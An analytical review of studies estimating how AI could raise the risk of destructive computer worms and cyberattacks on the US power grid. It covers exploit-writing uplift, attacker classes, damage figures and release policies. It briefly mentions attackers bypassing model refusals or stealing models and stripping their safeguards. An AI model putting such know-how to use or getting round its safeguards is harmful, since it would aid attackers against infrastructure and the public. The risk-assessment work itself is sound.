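Capability is the probability that an actor picked at random from the class could build and launch such a worm within a year. Willingness is the probability that at least one actor in the class would launch one if able. Next comes the chance that at least one class attacks during the year, which is one minus the chance that none of them does:

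P(at least one attack) = 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*)

Expected damage is this probability multiplied by the damage an attack would cause. Halstead and Righetti calculate it once for a baseline without further AI progress and once with the new capability, and the difference is the risk that AI adds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three classes have *p* of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, and that an attack costs $10 billion. The chance that none of them attacks is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 81%, which leaves a 19% chance of an attack and an expected damage of about $1.9 billion. If AI raises the first two values to 0.20 and 0.10, the chance of an attack rises to 35% and the expected damage to about $3.5 billion, an increase of about $1.6 billion a year.

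Multiplying the probabilities this way is correct only if the classes act independently. In 2017 they didn't, since North Korea and Russia both used exploits from the same leak. A widely available AI model would be a similar shared cause. Suppose the three classes in the example relied so heavily on one exploit that the less likely attackers struck only in years when the most likely one did. The chance of an attack would then equal the largest single *p*, and expected damage would be $1 billion before the change and $2 billion after it.

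The formula also counts only the first attack. Halstead and Righetti stopped there because a first attack might frighten companies into better security or inspire imitators, and they didn't see a good way to model either. This leaves out little damage when attacks are rare, but more when many more people can attack, which is the situation the report is about. In the example, counting one possible attack from every class would raise the expected damage from $1.9 billion to $2 billion before the change, but from $3.5 billion to $4 billion after it.

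### Who could attack, and who would

Halstead and Righetti ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute to estimate some of the inputs. They invited 33 people, a mix of cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have done very well in forecasting tournaments. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts replied. In a second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters and only 4 experts replied. The experts were people the organisers could easily reach, and some had also commented on drafts of the report. Respondents read a 16-page summary that left out Halstead and Righetti's own estimates. They didn't see one another's answers, so they couldn't revise their estimates after seeing the group's, as experts do in a Delphi study.

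The table gives the medians for the baseline, in percent. Each cell lists Halstead and Righetti's own estimate, then the experts', then the superforecasters'.

| Class | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest, given an exploit | At least one would attack if able |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, lone hobbyist | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 99 / 90 / 99 |
| OC2, lone professional | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5 | 8 / 0 / 7 | 85 / 85 / 99 |
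| OC3, team of ten | 6 / 1 / 25 | 33 / 5 / 50 | 4 / 60 / 90 |
| OC4, state team of 100 | 33 / 27 / 70 | 100 / 55 / 95 | 4 / 57 / 18 |
| OC5, state team of 1,000 | 95 / 94 / 95 | 100 / 98 / 99 | 3 / 35 / 5 |

The experts all agree that lone hackers can't write elite exploits and that the top states can. They disagree widely about actors in between. Some gave OC4 states a 1–5% chance of being able to write such exploits, while several others thought it more likely than not.

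The disagreement over willingness is larger. Halstead and Righetti rely on the historical record. Top-level states could probably have released destructive worms at any time since 1998, but NotPetya is the only case, a rate of about 4% a year. NotPetya also did considerable damage in Russia itself. North Korea collected only about $250,000 in ransom from WannaCry and later stole up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange, so it has little financial reason to go back to worms. Criminal gangs tend to avoid the attention that a major worm attracts. In 2008 one gang built Conficker, which infected about ten million machines, but hardly used it because so many investigators were watching.

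Those reasons justify a low number, but not necessarily one as low as 4%. The OC3 class contains hundreds of groups, possibly including terrorist organisations, and one would be enough. A war could also change what a state is willing to do.

Multiplying the medians in the table shows how much depends on this. The annual chance of at least one attack is about 4% using Halstead and Righetti's figures, 26% using the superforecasters' and 38% using the experts'. This method is cruder than Halstead and Righetti's Monte Carlo simulation, which draws repeatedly from the whole range of each uncertain input, but it allows a rough check against history. Both attacks since 2009 came in the same year, so one of the seventeen years from 2009 to 2025 had an attack, or about 6%. At 38% a year, we'd expect six or seven such years. Most of the experts' figure comes from their 35% estimate for the willingness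 of top-level states, which is the median of four people's answers.

The survey also shows a problem with treating the exploit as the bottleneck. The experts' median chance that a lone professional could finish the worm, even with a ready-made elite exploit, rounds to zero. If they are right, AI that writes only the exploit wouldn't enable these hackers to attack. If we instead use Halstead and Righetti's 8% for the remaining work and their 85% for willingness, and raise the exploit figure to 25%, then *p* for OC2 is 0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85, or under 2%. If AI also does the remaining work, *p* is 21%. So the added risk may depend less on the exploit than on how much of the remaining work the same AI system can do.

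Halstead and Righetti also treat a whole class as one actor, assuming that all its members have the same capability, but AI that helps 25% of OC2 hackers doesn't affect them equally. If there are 10,000 such hackers, which is the low estimate, 2,500 would have an elite exploit, and if 8% of those could finish the worm, 200 people would be able to attack. The chance that at least one of the 200 is willing is about 87% if one hacker in a hundred is willing, but about 2% if one in ten thousand is. The formula can't distinguish these cases because it has no term for the number of actors. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge in a footnote that including such a term might have been better.

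### What a worm costs

Halstead and Righetti estimated the damage themselves rather than asking the respondents, because they considered it a question of economics. Their figure includes the losses of infected companies and of their suppliers and customers. Such losses are hard to establish even for past attacks. In one congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

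Halstead and Righetti found one study of NotPetya's losses with a published method, by Crosignani and colleagues (2023). It adds up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine. It then estimates that those companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion in revenue, by comparing them with similar companies that had no link to a victim. The total may be too high because some of the lost sales went to competitors or happened later, or too low because it leaves out Ukraine, which had three-quarters of the infections. A second estimate, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about lost GDP, is $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti trust the Crosignani study more and settle on about $10 billion.

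The cost of WannaCry is even less certain, and the paper puts it between about $1 billion and $4 billion. The upper limit assumes that each of the 230,000 infections cost as much as a NotPetya infection, although WannaCry did less harm to each machine. The lower figure is scaled up from losses at English hospitals. Published estimates for the English health service run from £5.9 million to £92 million, so scaling up from this one victim can give very different totals.

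Both attacks could have been much worse. WannaCry had a kill switch that stopped it from encrypting files if a certain web address was live, and a researcher registered that address about seven hours into the attack. NotPetya's creators had limited it to networks connected with Ukraine. Microsoft had already issued a patch for the flaw that both worms used.

To estimate the worst case, Halstead and Righetti first extrapolate from WannaCry's actual growth. The worm was doubling about every 1.2 hours when the researcher stopped it. They assume that it keeps spreading at that rate, that no machine has the patch, and that damage rises in proportion to infections.

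| Extra hours of spread | Infected machines | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (actual) | 230,000 | $2 billion |
| 4 | 2 million | $21 billion |
| 6 | 8 million | $66 billion |
| 8 | 24 million | $210 billion |
| 12 | 248 million | $2.2 trillion |

The damage estimate depends almost entirely on when the calculation stops. Extending it from six hours to eight triples the damage. After about thirteen hours, the calculated number of infected machines exceeds the roughly 400 million that were vulnerable.

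Halstead and Righetti give several reasons why such a calculation gives too high a figure. A worm slows down as it runs out of new machines to infect, probably once it has infected a third to a half of the vulnerable ones. Meanwhile, defenders disconnect their networks and install patches, although attackers can limit the effect of this by delaying the destruction until the worm has spread. Damage also grows more slowly than infections. A company with a tenth of its computers encrypted may already have to close, so infecting the rest adds much less damage. A repair method that works on one machine can also be reused on others.

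They also estimate the cost in two other ways. If a global NotPetya had cost every country 0.5% of its GDP, the minister's figure for Ukraine, the total would have been $408 billion. If it had destroyed 5% of the world's two billion computers, they calculate that replacing them at $500 each would have cost $25 billion. Those inputs multiply to $50 billion, though the difference hardly matters beside the other uncertainties. As a check, they use the Bashe scenarios of a global ransomware worm from the insurer Lloyd's, in which losses range from $85 billion to $193 billion.

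The figure of about $100 billion is therefore a judgement about where these estimates cluster after some discounting, not the result of a single calculation. It also refers to 2017. Newer versions of Windows blocked WannaCry, and monitoring software now looks for suspicious behaviour as well as known malicious code, so Halstead and Righetti treat damage on that scale as near the top of what a worm could do today. Their discussion of damage gives a range of $10 billion to $150 billion, but the risk model uses $1 billion to $150 billion and another calculation uses $10 billion to $100 billion, so the range behind a given result needs checking.

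### How much the uplift adds

Halstead and Righetti gave their respondents a condition they call Elite Exploit Uplift, in which a study at the end of 2025 finds that access to the most advanced AI models enables 25% of OC2 hackers to find a flaw and write an elite exploit for it in three months of full-time work. By default, the models are open-weight and have no safeguards.

With this condition, the risk model puts the increase in expected annual damage from the first attack at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion. The upper end of each group's 90% interval is ten to a hundred times the lower end. The agreement between the groups is less reassuring because all three sets of results use the authors' damage range, and Halstead and Righetti moved some of their own capability estimates for the middle classes towards the survey's answers.

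They also asked the first-wave respondents about the risk directly, without the formula. The experts' median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 rose to 41%, 3.5 times their baseline. The superforecasters' median tripled to 15%. Combined with a damage range of $10 billion to $100 billion, the baselines imply expected losses of $2.4 billion a year for the experts (90% interval: $470 million to $12 billion) and $990 million for the superforecasters ($110 million to $7.8 billion). These are close to the historical average, which Halstead and Righetti put at around $1 billion a year.

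Respondents gave much larger numbers when asked about total damage from all such worms in a year. The median rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion among the experts and from $10 billion to $33 billion among the superforecasters. Halstead and Righetti list this increase "to tens of billions of dollars" among the main findings in their summary, but in the body of the report they call the baseline figures implausible because those figures are about ten times the historical average.

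Very unlikely catastrophes explain part of the excess. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance to damage of between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and that alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected total. People find it hard to tell a 0.1% probability from a 0.01% one, but here the choice could change the result by billions. The ratios are probably more useful than the amounts, because respondents who disagreed about the current danger from worms still mostly thought that the uplift would multiply it by between two and five.

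### Defenders, safeguards and a head start

An AI system that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them as well as help attackers exploit them. When Halstead and Righetti calculate the added risk, they explicitly assume that defenders gain nothing. They discuss the balance between offence and defence separately, citing Lohn (2025) for the view that the overall effect is disputed and hard to model.

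In their own analysis, Halstead and Righetti follow the steps from the discovery of a flaw to its repair. AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster. It also helps attackers write exploits and software makers write patches. It helps much less with the last step, when millions of users have to install the patch. Between 2008 and 2014, it took around 100 days for half of users to do so. Halstead and Righetti think that 90% of users of widely used software now install a patch within two weeks to three months, but they found no good recent data. Until users install the patch, attackers can use an exploit that AI may have written in hours.

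They therefore expect new AI capabilities to increase the risk from worms for two weeks to three months. After that, it is unclear whether the risk will rise or fall. Software makers can use the same AI to remove flaws before they release a product, which might start to lower the risk after 6 to 12 months, as new versions replace old ones. A model that keeps finding flaws in software already in use would counteract this benefit.

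This doesn't fit easily with the formula, which gives a figure for a whole year and assumes no benefit to defenders. If most of the extra danger falls in the first three months, an annual figure that assumes it lasts all year is too high. The direct survey estimates may partly avoid this problem, since respondents could take defence into account. Several mentioned a dangerous period just after a new capability appears.

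In the first wave, Halstead and Righetti also asked how two other release policies would change the risk of a $10 billion worm. Under the first, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse requests for exploits and tries to block attempts to get around the refusals. Under the second, the public gets that restricted version for four months while selected defenders (Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three organisations of vetted security researchers) use an unrestricted one. The developer then publishes the unrestricted model for anyone to download.

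The median expert and the median superforecaster thought each policy would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected little effect. They thought refusals would mainly stop lone hackers, since better-equipped groups could bypass the refusals or steal the model, remove its safeguards and sell exploits as a service. Many doubted that four months was long enough to find and repair so many flaws. Some said the open release at the end would cancel much of the benefit, because attackers could then use the model indefinitely.

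The first objection is weaker than it may appear. Lone hackers are the group that the uplift is supposed to make more capable, and nearly everyone surveyed believes that some of them would attack. A safeguard that stops only lone hackers would therefore remove much of the added risk, as long as nobody sells them what they need.

### What the scenario leaves out

Touzet and colleagues' complaint about incomplete chains only partly applies to the current version of Halstead and Righetti's report. It traces a path from an AI capability through the attackers and their motives to losses across the economy, and supports most of those links with some evidence. It largely assumes that attackers have access to the AI, since the main results suppose an open-weight model with no safeguards. Defence is reflected in the damage range and discussed separately, but has no term of its own in the formula.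 Recovery appears only through its costs, so the formula can't show how much a company would save by restoring its systems in two days instead of six weeks.

Halstead and Righetti exclude espionage, physical damage, worms that change their code after release, and worms that only flood networks with traffic or recruit machines for later attacks. Most of these exclusions make the scenario easier to study without affecting its result. Excluding self-changing worms is more serious, because they may get around the bottleneck that the rest of the argument depends on.

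Halstead and Righetti count only economic losses, not health or geopolitical effects. WannaCry's best-known victim was the English health service, but their estimate includes a cancelled operation only as a cost to the hospital, if at all. NotPetya was part of a long Russian campaign against Ukraine, and they leave out its effect on that conflict. They acknowledge that even the economic measure is biased, because it gives equal weight to a dollar lost in Ukraine and a dollar lost in Germany, although the loss matters more to the person in Ukraine.

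### Claude Mythos and the forecasts

The survey also asked when Elite Exploit Uplift would arrive. Halstead and Righetti's summary gives a median answer of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, but a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Claude Mythos appeared in April 2026, about three months after the last survey responses.

Until then, AI models had been much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic had asked its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Given the same task, Mythos produced 181 working exploits. In another test it wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently patched flaws in the core of Windows, the first of them 31 minutes after the patch came out. This speed is especially relevant to worms because WannaCry and NotPetya both used a flaw that Microsoft had already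 patched. An attacker who can write an exploit within an hour of a patch's release can use it for nearly the whole time that people take to install the patch.

Halstead and Righetti say that the forecasts now look conservative, but they don't claim that the threshold has been reached. None of the exploits Anthropic described met all four conditions for an elite exploit. The closest gave complete remote control of FreeBSD servers without any user action, but FreeBSD runs on far fewer than ten million systems. The results also come from the developer, whose expert teams had very large amounts of computing power, so they don't show what a moderately skilled hacker could do in three months. Anthropic also hadn't released Mythos to the public without strong safeguards. It first gave access to about 150 vetted organisations that defend software, which is similar to the survey's head start but without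 a planned open release afterwards.

Halstead and Righetti conclude that nobody can easily rule out that a Mythos-level model would meet the condition if it were open-weight and had no safeguards. They want AI companies to test for elite exploits and to consider what they would do if a model could write them. If Peter Haigh of the NCSC is right that open-weight models will approach the abilities of today's best systems during 2027, the access that Halstead and Righetti assumed for the sake of argument could exist well before the dates their respondents gave. A trial with human participants could measure whether a quarter of lone professionals could write an elite exploit in three months with such a model, but the evidence on Mythos so far comes from experts working for its developer.

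## Three analyses of an attack on the power grid

A worm can do great damage with one piece of attack code because the same code works on millions of machines. The US power grid belongs to many companies with different equipment, so breaking into one control room gives an attacker much less. The possible losses are larger, though, because nearly everything else in the economy needs electricity.

Three analyses of an attack on the power grid start from different points. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, assumes that malware has damaged 50 generators and estimates the resulting cost. SaferAI's grid scenario, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), starts with an attacker and a target. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (Matthew van der Merwe, 2026)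 starts with a loss of $100 billion and works back to what an attacker would have to do to cause it.

All three analyses depend on how grids fail. Generators have to supply almost exactly as much power as customers use at every moment. If a large imbalance appears, protective devices disconnect lines and generators to save them from damage. Those disconnections can create a new imbalance elsewhere, and the blackout spreads, or "cascades", to customers of power companies that weren't attacked. A cascade leaves most equipment intact, so operators can usually restore power within about a day. Outages from physical damage last much longer, because a large transformer can take years to replace.

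### From fifty damaged generators to an economic loss

In the Lloyd's scenario, a group that nobody ever identifies hires programmers who know the systems power companies use. They spend months on research and then install malware in control rooms, where it lies dormant while a second team watches for signs of discovery. The malware reaches more than 100 sites, but protective equipment prevents the attack from working at 57% of them. Because one control room usually runs several generators, the attackers still gain control of over 70, and in July they damage 50. Other plants disconnect to avoid damage, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC lose power.

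Lloyd's calculated three variants. In the table, "equivalent days" converts a gradual recovery into days with the whole region dark, so two days with half the region dark count as one.

| Variant | Damaged generators | Time to restore 90% | Equivalent days | Direct loss of business revenue | Loss to the US economy over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 50 | 2 weeks | 3.78 | $60.9 billion | $243 billion |
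| S2 | 50 | 3 weeks | 8.08 | $130.2 billion | $544 billion |
| X1 | 100 | 4 weeks | 13.83 | $222.8 billion | $1,024 billion |

S1 and S2 have the same number of damaged generators, but the loss is more than twice as large in S2 because power comes back more slowly. The direct loss works out to $16.1 billion per equivalent day in all three variants. The damage to machinery therefore affects this estimate almost entirely through the time it takes to restore power.

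That daily figure is probably high. Lloyd's puts the region's share of US production at 32%, and the US economy produced about $18 trillion in 2015, so the region produced roughly $16 billion a day. The comparison is rough, because revenue includes companies' sales to one another and output doesn't. But it suggests that the estimate makes little allowance for companies that keep running on backup generators or make up lost production later. The five-year losses are four to five times as large again. To calculate them, Lloyd's assumes that exports from the affected area stop completely and that labour productivity and consumption there fall by half for as long as the power is out.

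### Why the power would stay off

Lloyd's attributes the two-week outage to the power companies' caution as well as the damage. The attack breaks fifty generators but leaves most of the region's plants undamaged. The companies don't know what destroyed the generators, so they keep healthy ones disconnected for fear of losing them too. Lloyd's estimates the length of the outage separately, in a technical appendix, but the scenario still depends on how cautious the operators would be.

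Such caution has some precedent. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern US, shut its pipeline for about six days although the attackers had encrypted only its office computers. But fuel stations keep stocks, while a city has hardly any stored electricity, so the pressure to reconnect a grid would be much greater. The attackers in the Lloyd's scenario also strike only once, so if the first plants restarted without trouble, the others would have less reason to wait. According to UC Santa Cruz (2024), the recorded Industroyer attacks on Ukraine's grid caused local blackouts that lasted hours, and operators had to fix the problem on the spot and reconnect to the main system.

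The effect of an attack also depends on the season. Power companies keep spare capacity, but much of it is already in use during a hot July. *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022) simulated New York State's grid and found that a cyberattack or a heatwave alone caused little or no shortage of power, but that the two together caused one. Doubling the attacker's budget raised the shortage from 2.4 to 21.8 gigawatts. A fairly small increase in the size of an attack may therefore turn almost no shortage into a severe one.

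Such results vary with the model of the grid. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University complain that much existing work relies on synthetic or outdated grid layouts, and that studies often reach conflicting results because they simulate basic processes differently.

Lloyd's gives most support to the later links, wider damage and recovery, although its central assumption about recovery is open to doubt. It supports the execution of the attack less well. Experts designed the attack and others reviewed its plausibility, but Lloyd's published only "superficial details" for security reasons, so outsiders can't check much of it. A US government test in 2007 wrecked a generator through its controls, but the testers had switched off the protective equipment. On defence, Lloyd's assumes that a few companies notice odd network traffic, wipe the affected machines and tell nobody. If one of them had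 warned the rest, the attackers might have lost many sites at once.

The scenario assumes the attackers' motive and includes no AI system, so it does not cover capability or access in the sense used here. A stress test for insurers does not need to cover these. Lloyd's calls the event improbable but places it within the 1-in-200 benchmark that insurers must be able to survive.

### An attacker who limits the damage

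SaferAI works through the steps that Lloyd's assumes. Its attacker is a leading cyber-capable institution, at level OC4, that wants to be able to black out a large part of the US grid at short notice in a future crisis. The attacker aims to cause billions of dollars in direct losses and damage public confidence without provoking "unequivocal retaliation". The target is a large power company such as Duke Energy's distribution business in North and South Carolina, which has 7–9 million customers. SaferAI rates the company's defences between the third and fourth of RAND's five security levels, so attacker and defender are fairly evenly matched. In the scenario, about 1 million customers lose power.

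This makes the actors and defence links much more specific than in Lloyd's account. The ratings come from a published scale, but SaferAI used its own judgement to set the attacker's intentions, which determine the size of the attack. An attacker with the same skills but less fear of retaliation might try to cut off all 7–9 million customers.

Lloyd's figures allow a rough check on the expected loss. Lloyd's puts direct losses at $16.1 billion a day for 93 million people, or about $173 per person per day. If each of SaferAI's customers stands for 2.5 people, the direct loss in its scenario would be about $430 million a day. Losses would pass $1 billion on the third day but take more than three weeks to reach $10 billion. "Billions in direct economic losses" therefore implies either an outage of at least several days or unusually costly damage, and here too much of the harm depends on how quickly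 power is restored.

### Working back from $100 billion

GovAI starts with $100 billion in economic damage and works backward to the outage needed to cause it. It estimates that an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. The question is then whether anyone could cause an outage that large.

The estimate is consistent with Lloyd's direct losses. At $173 per person per day, 100 million people would lose $100 billion in just under six days. If we count Lloyd's five-year losses, the S1 variant reaches $100 billion after little more than a day and a half of total blackout. The choice of losses can therefore change the required length of blackout by a factor of about four, so a threshold in dollars needs to state which losses it includes.

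GovAI also finds that the required attack would be four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. In the best-known case, Russian military hackers cut off power to over 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours in 2015, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). TechCentral puts the outage at six hours. A hundred million people is 500 times as many, and a week is 28 times as long, which together make a factor of 14,000, or slightly more than four orders of magnitude.

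A cascading failure might provide much of the first factor, since it spreads to places the attackers didn't attack, but it doesn't provide the second, because operators begin restoring power at once.

GovAI analyses two pathways that could meet the requirement. In the first, attackers physically damage critical equipment, so the outage lasts as long as the repairs. In the second, they trigger a cascading blackout and then keep operators from ending it. The Lloyd's scenario combines parts of both, because attackers wreck some generators and fear keeps the rest disconnected.

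### Dozens to hundreds of targets

GovAI finds no single narrow technical bottleneck on either pathway. In the worm scenario, an elite exploit removes one large obstacle, and the worm then spreads by itself. To attack a grid, by contrast, attackers have to enter company networks, understand the industrial equipment, know how the grid will react, and stay hidden until everything is ready. The attacking group in the Lloyd's scenario needs programmers, a team to watch for signs of discovery, and power engineers to estimate the effect. An AI system that did one of these jobs perfectly would still leave the attackers to do the others.

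In GovAI's view, attackers are limited by their operational capacity to coordinate these abilities against dozens to hundreds of targets. As an invented example of why the number matters, suppose attackers need 50 generators, and each one they compromise has an 80% chance of still being under their control on the day of the attack. If they compromise exactly 50, the chance that they still control all of them is about 1 in 70,000. If they compromise 70, the chance that they still control at least 50 is about 97%, but they have to find, enter and watch 40% more generators, and each is another opportunity for someone to notice. The calculation also assumes that the attackers lose control of each generator independently, when one software update or shared warning could make them lose many at once.

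The Council on Foreign Relations, a US policy institute, mentions a scenario with fewer targets, in which disrupting just nine transformers causes widespread outages. This may be compatible with GovAI's analysis, because nine well-chosen failures might start a large blackout without leaving 100 million people without power for a week. But if a few targets were also enough to sustain a blackout of that size, coordination would be a much smaller obstacle than GovAI believes.

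### If AI supplied the coordination

AI systems might also provide coordination. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes AI programs that could tirelessly look for weaknesses, adapt to defences and attack many targets at once. Cost may not be much of an obstacle. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run in AISI's Zero Energy test was $168. At that price, a hundred runs would cost about $17,000, far below the $1 million budget of a well-known criminal group.

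Even a hundred such runs would not amount to an attack on the grid, because the test included no security team and no industrial equipment. Grid attackers would have to keep their access for months and then carry out every part of the attack at the same time. A test of GovAI's bottleneck would require an AI system to maintain access to many separately defended networks at once and use them together to cause a physical effect in a simulated grid.

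GovAI argues that an AI system that could enable lower-skilled attackers to cause a $100 billion blackout would probably create more serious risks in other domains as well. This is plausible, because the ability to manage a long operation with many parts is useful for much more than blackouts. Warning signs should then appear in other domains first, so GovAI concludes that the grid scenario is poorly suited to triggering costly measures designed for it alone.

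That conclusion depends on how a developer responds to the other alarms. General restrictions on the model would also apply to attacks on the grid, but filters that cover only questions about biology would not hinder someone planning one. So the argument is stronger against a special safeguard for grids than against broad limits on models that can run large operations.

### Retaliation and open war

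The most capable states may already be able to carry out the $100 billion attack. GovAI thinks it is unclear how making the attack easier for them would change the risk, because the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to restrain them outside active conflict.

Judging by the attacker in SaferAI's scenario, fear of retaliation may also make an attack smaller instead of preventing it. A state that would never black out 100 million people might still black out one million if it expected a mild response. GovAI's argument concerns the larger attack, so it is less reassuring about the smaller one.

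This kind of restraint also requires that the victim can work out whom to punish. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* adds that stealthier attacks would weaken the threat of retaliation and could become more likely. In the Lloyd's scenario, investigators suspect a few hostile states but never identify the perpetrators. Even so, a government whose capital has just lost electricity may retaliate without waiting for proof. An attack on a hundred sites also leaves a great deal of evidence, so a state that counted on staying anonymous would be taking a large risk.

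*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggests that non-state groups, such as terrorists, could be more willing than states to attack critical infrastructure because they are less accountable or less afraid of retaliation. Their main obstacle is a lack of capability, so an AI system that gave them that capability would add much more risk than it would if a cautious state had it.

War would change the calculation for states too, as GovAI's qualification implies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises a state's chance of being able to carry out the attack from 50% to 90%. If there is a 2% chance that the state would want to attack, AI raises the probability of an attack from 1% to 1.8%. If war has raised the chance that it would want to attack to 50%, AI raises the probability of an attack from 25% to 45%. The same AI system therefore adds 25 times as much risk in wartime.

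AI could also matter during a war by shortening the time needed to prepare an attack. The attackers in the Lloyd's scenario need many months, so a state that hadn't started before the fighting would probably be too late. If AI cut the preparation to weeks, the state could start after the war began. A state's willingness to attack in peacetime would then be a poor guide to the risk, and analysts would also need to estimate the chance of war.

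Recent events give only weak evidence. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* warned of a growing danger to the US energy system after airstrikes in February 2026. In late March, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported that the US had still avoided a large-scale breach of its grid. We can't tell from the absence of such a breach whether Iran held back or was unable to do more.

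### A lower threshold

GovAI considers grid attacks that cause $10 billion in damage "qualitatively easier" and suggests that they may provide more useful thresholds for triggering safeguards. Based on Lloyd's figures for direct losses, a blackout affecting 93 million people would reach $10 billion in about 15 hours, so attackers who managed to start a cascade on that scale wouldn't have to spend days keeping operators from restoring power. Cutting off about 8 million people for a week would cause the same loss.

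These figures are rough because losses don't accumulate at a constant rate. Lloyd's cites an estimate that power interruptions cost the US about $96 billion in an ordinary year, two-thirds of it from interruptions of five minutes or less. The first minutes of an outage are evidently expensive, which would make the lower threshold somewhat easier to reach. The larger attack would be unusual, causing about a year's worth of these costs in one week.

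Even the lower threshold is a large loss, about what NotPetya cost. A developer that waits for evidence that its model could enable a $100 billion blackout would be waiting for a threat ten times as large. But more attackers might reach the lower threshold without AI, so to show that its model makes a difference, a developer would also have to estimate what attackers could do without AI.

### Deaths

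A threshold in dollars is a poor measure of deaths in a blackout. The Lloyd's report describes heat deaths in nursing homes, hospital equipment that stops when backup generators fail, road and industrial accidents, and injuries in riots. It puts the number of people who need treatment after a chemical plant contaminates the water supply at 10,000. But its chapter on direct impacts gives no death toll, and its headline losses are property, revenue and GDP.

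These measures give little weight to what happens in people's homes. Households use 36% of the electricity in the regions Lloyd's studied, but they bear only 2% of the cost of ordinary US power interruptions in the estimate it cites. If 1,000 nursing-home residents died of heat, the loss of business revenue would hardly change, but those deaths alone would reach GovAI's lower threshold if each life were valued at $10 million.

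Counting deaths could also change which attack looks worst. A blackout across 15 states may cost more than $10 billion but end overnight, before most hospitals run out of generator fuel. A two-week outage in one hot city may cost less but kill more people, because fuel runs out, prescriptions lapse and homes keep getting hotter. To compare the two, an analyst would need to estimate the economic loss and the number of deaths for each day without power.

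## Pathway diagrams and Bayesian networks

The worm and grid studies each follow one kind of attack closely. Other researchers develop methods for mapping the steps from capability to harm in almost any scenario. They focus on which steps an analyst should draw, how the steps affect one another, and how to combine their probabilities. Because they aim for general methods, they offer less evidence about any particular attack.

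### A path from hazard to consequence

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) covers six catastrophic risks, including cyber offence. Chin classifies each risk on seven dimensions and then draws a path from hazard to harm.

| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Cyber offence |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate harm or accident | Intentional |
| Competency | Harm because the AI succeeds or because it fails | Competent |
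| Entity | Humans, AI or both as the source of the risk | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent or interactions between several | Single agent |
| Linearity | A direct chain, or feedback loops and cascades | Linear |
| Reach | Harm to those involved or to third parties | Internalised |
| Order | A direct effect or the effect of an earlier effect | First-order |

The path begins when a developer builds and releases a model with offensive cyber capabilities, which is the hazard. A malicious actor then uses it to attack targets in different areas. Possible consequences include compromised critical infrastructure, disrupted supply chains and more international conflict. Chin notes that society could intervene by limiting the model's capabilities, strengthening cyber defences or containing the damage.

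Two of the classifications don't fit these consequences. Chin classes cyber offence as a linear risk, yet lists supply-chain disruption among its effects and illustrates non-linear risk with a small disruption that spreads through a global supply chain. "Internalised" is also doubtful, because the Crosignani study of NotPetya found that the victims' customers lost about four times as much as the victims. The labels matter because Chin recommends different measures for each. An analyst who accepted "linear" and "internalised" would use ordinary risk-management techniques and might never consider the methods Chin suggests for harm to third parties.

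Chin also says that the path to harm is less direct for cyberattacks than for chemical or biological weapons, because the harm depends on the target. A diagram therefore needs more than a single arrow from "attack" to "harm". Chin's historical precedent is Stuxnet, a worm designed for industrial control systems that reportedly put 1,000 centrifuges out of use at an Iranian enrichment plant. Stuxnet is good evidence that malicious code can wreck equipment, but it is of little use for predicting what an attack would do to a hospital or a bank. Chin acknowledges that each diagram covers only one scenario and gives no probabilities or severities.

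### What three probabilities hide

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, adds estimates of likelihood and severity. It adapts a method that engineers use for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. An assessor starts from a feature of an AI system, such as its knowledge of programming, and traces the steps to a harm. The assessor then works backward from possible harms, which can reveal steps the assessor missed when working forward.

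Between steps, the assessor names the mechanism that spreads or enlarges the harm, using a catalogue of what Wisakanto and colleagues call "propagation operators". In one of their examples, careless developers misuse a code-writing system, and self-replicating scripts exploit further flaws. Similar weaknesses then build up across critical infrastructure, where police and other outsiders can't see them, until coordinated attacks damage the economy. The path includes wider damage that capability tests don't cover, but it omits who coordinates the attacks and what they want.

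To combine the steps, Wisakanto and colleagues give a formula that they describe as simplified:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that". The middle factor has to cover both access and actors, and the last one has to cover execution, defence, and every kind of damage. Suppose the last factor is 10% for attacks on hospitals. Criminals may get into only 10% of the networks and cause a long outage every time, or they may get into all of them while backups prevent a long outage at 90% of the hospitals. If AI then gets the criminals into every network, the last factor rises to 100% in the first case and stays at 10% in the second, and nobody could tell from the three numbers which would happen.

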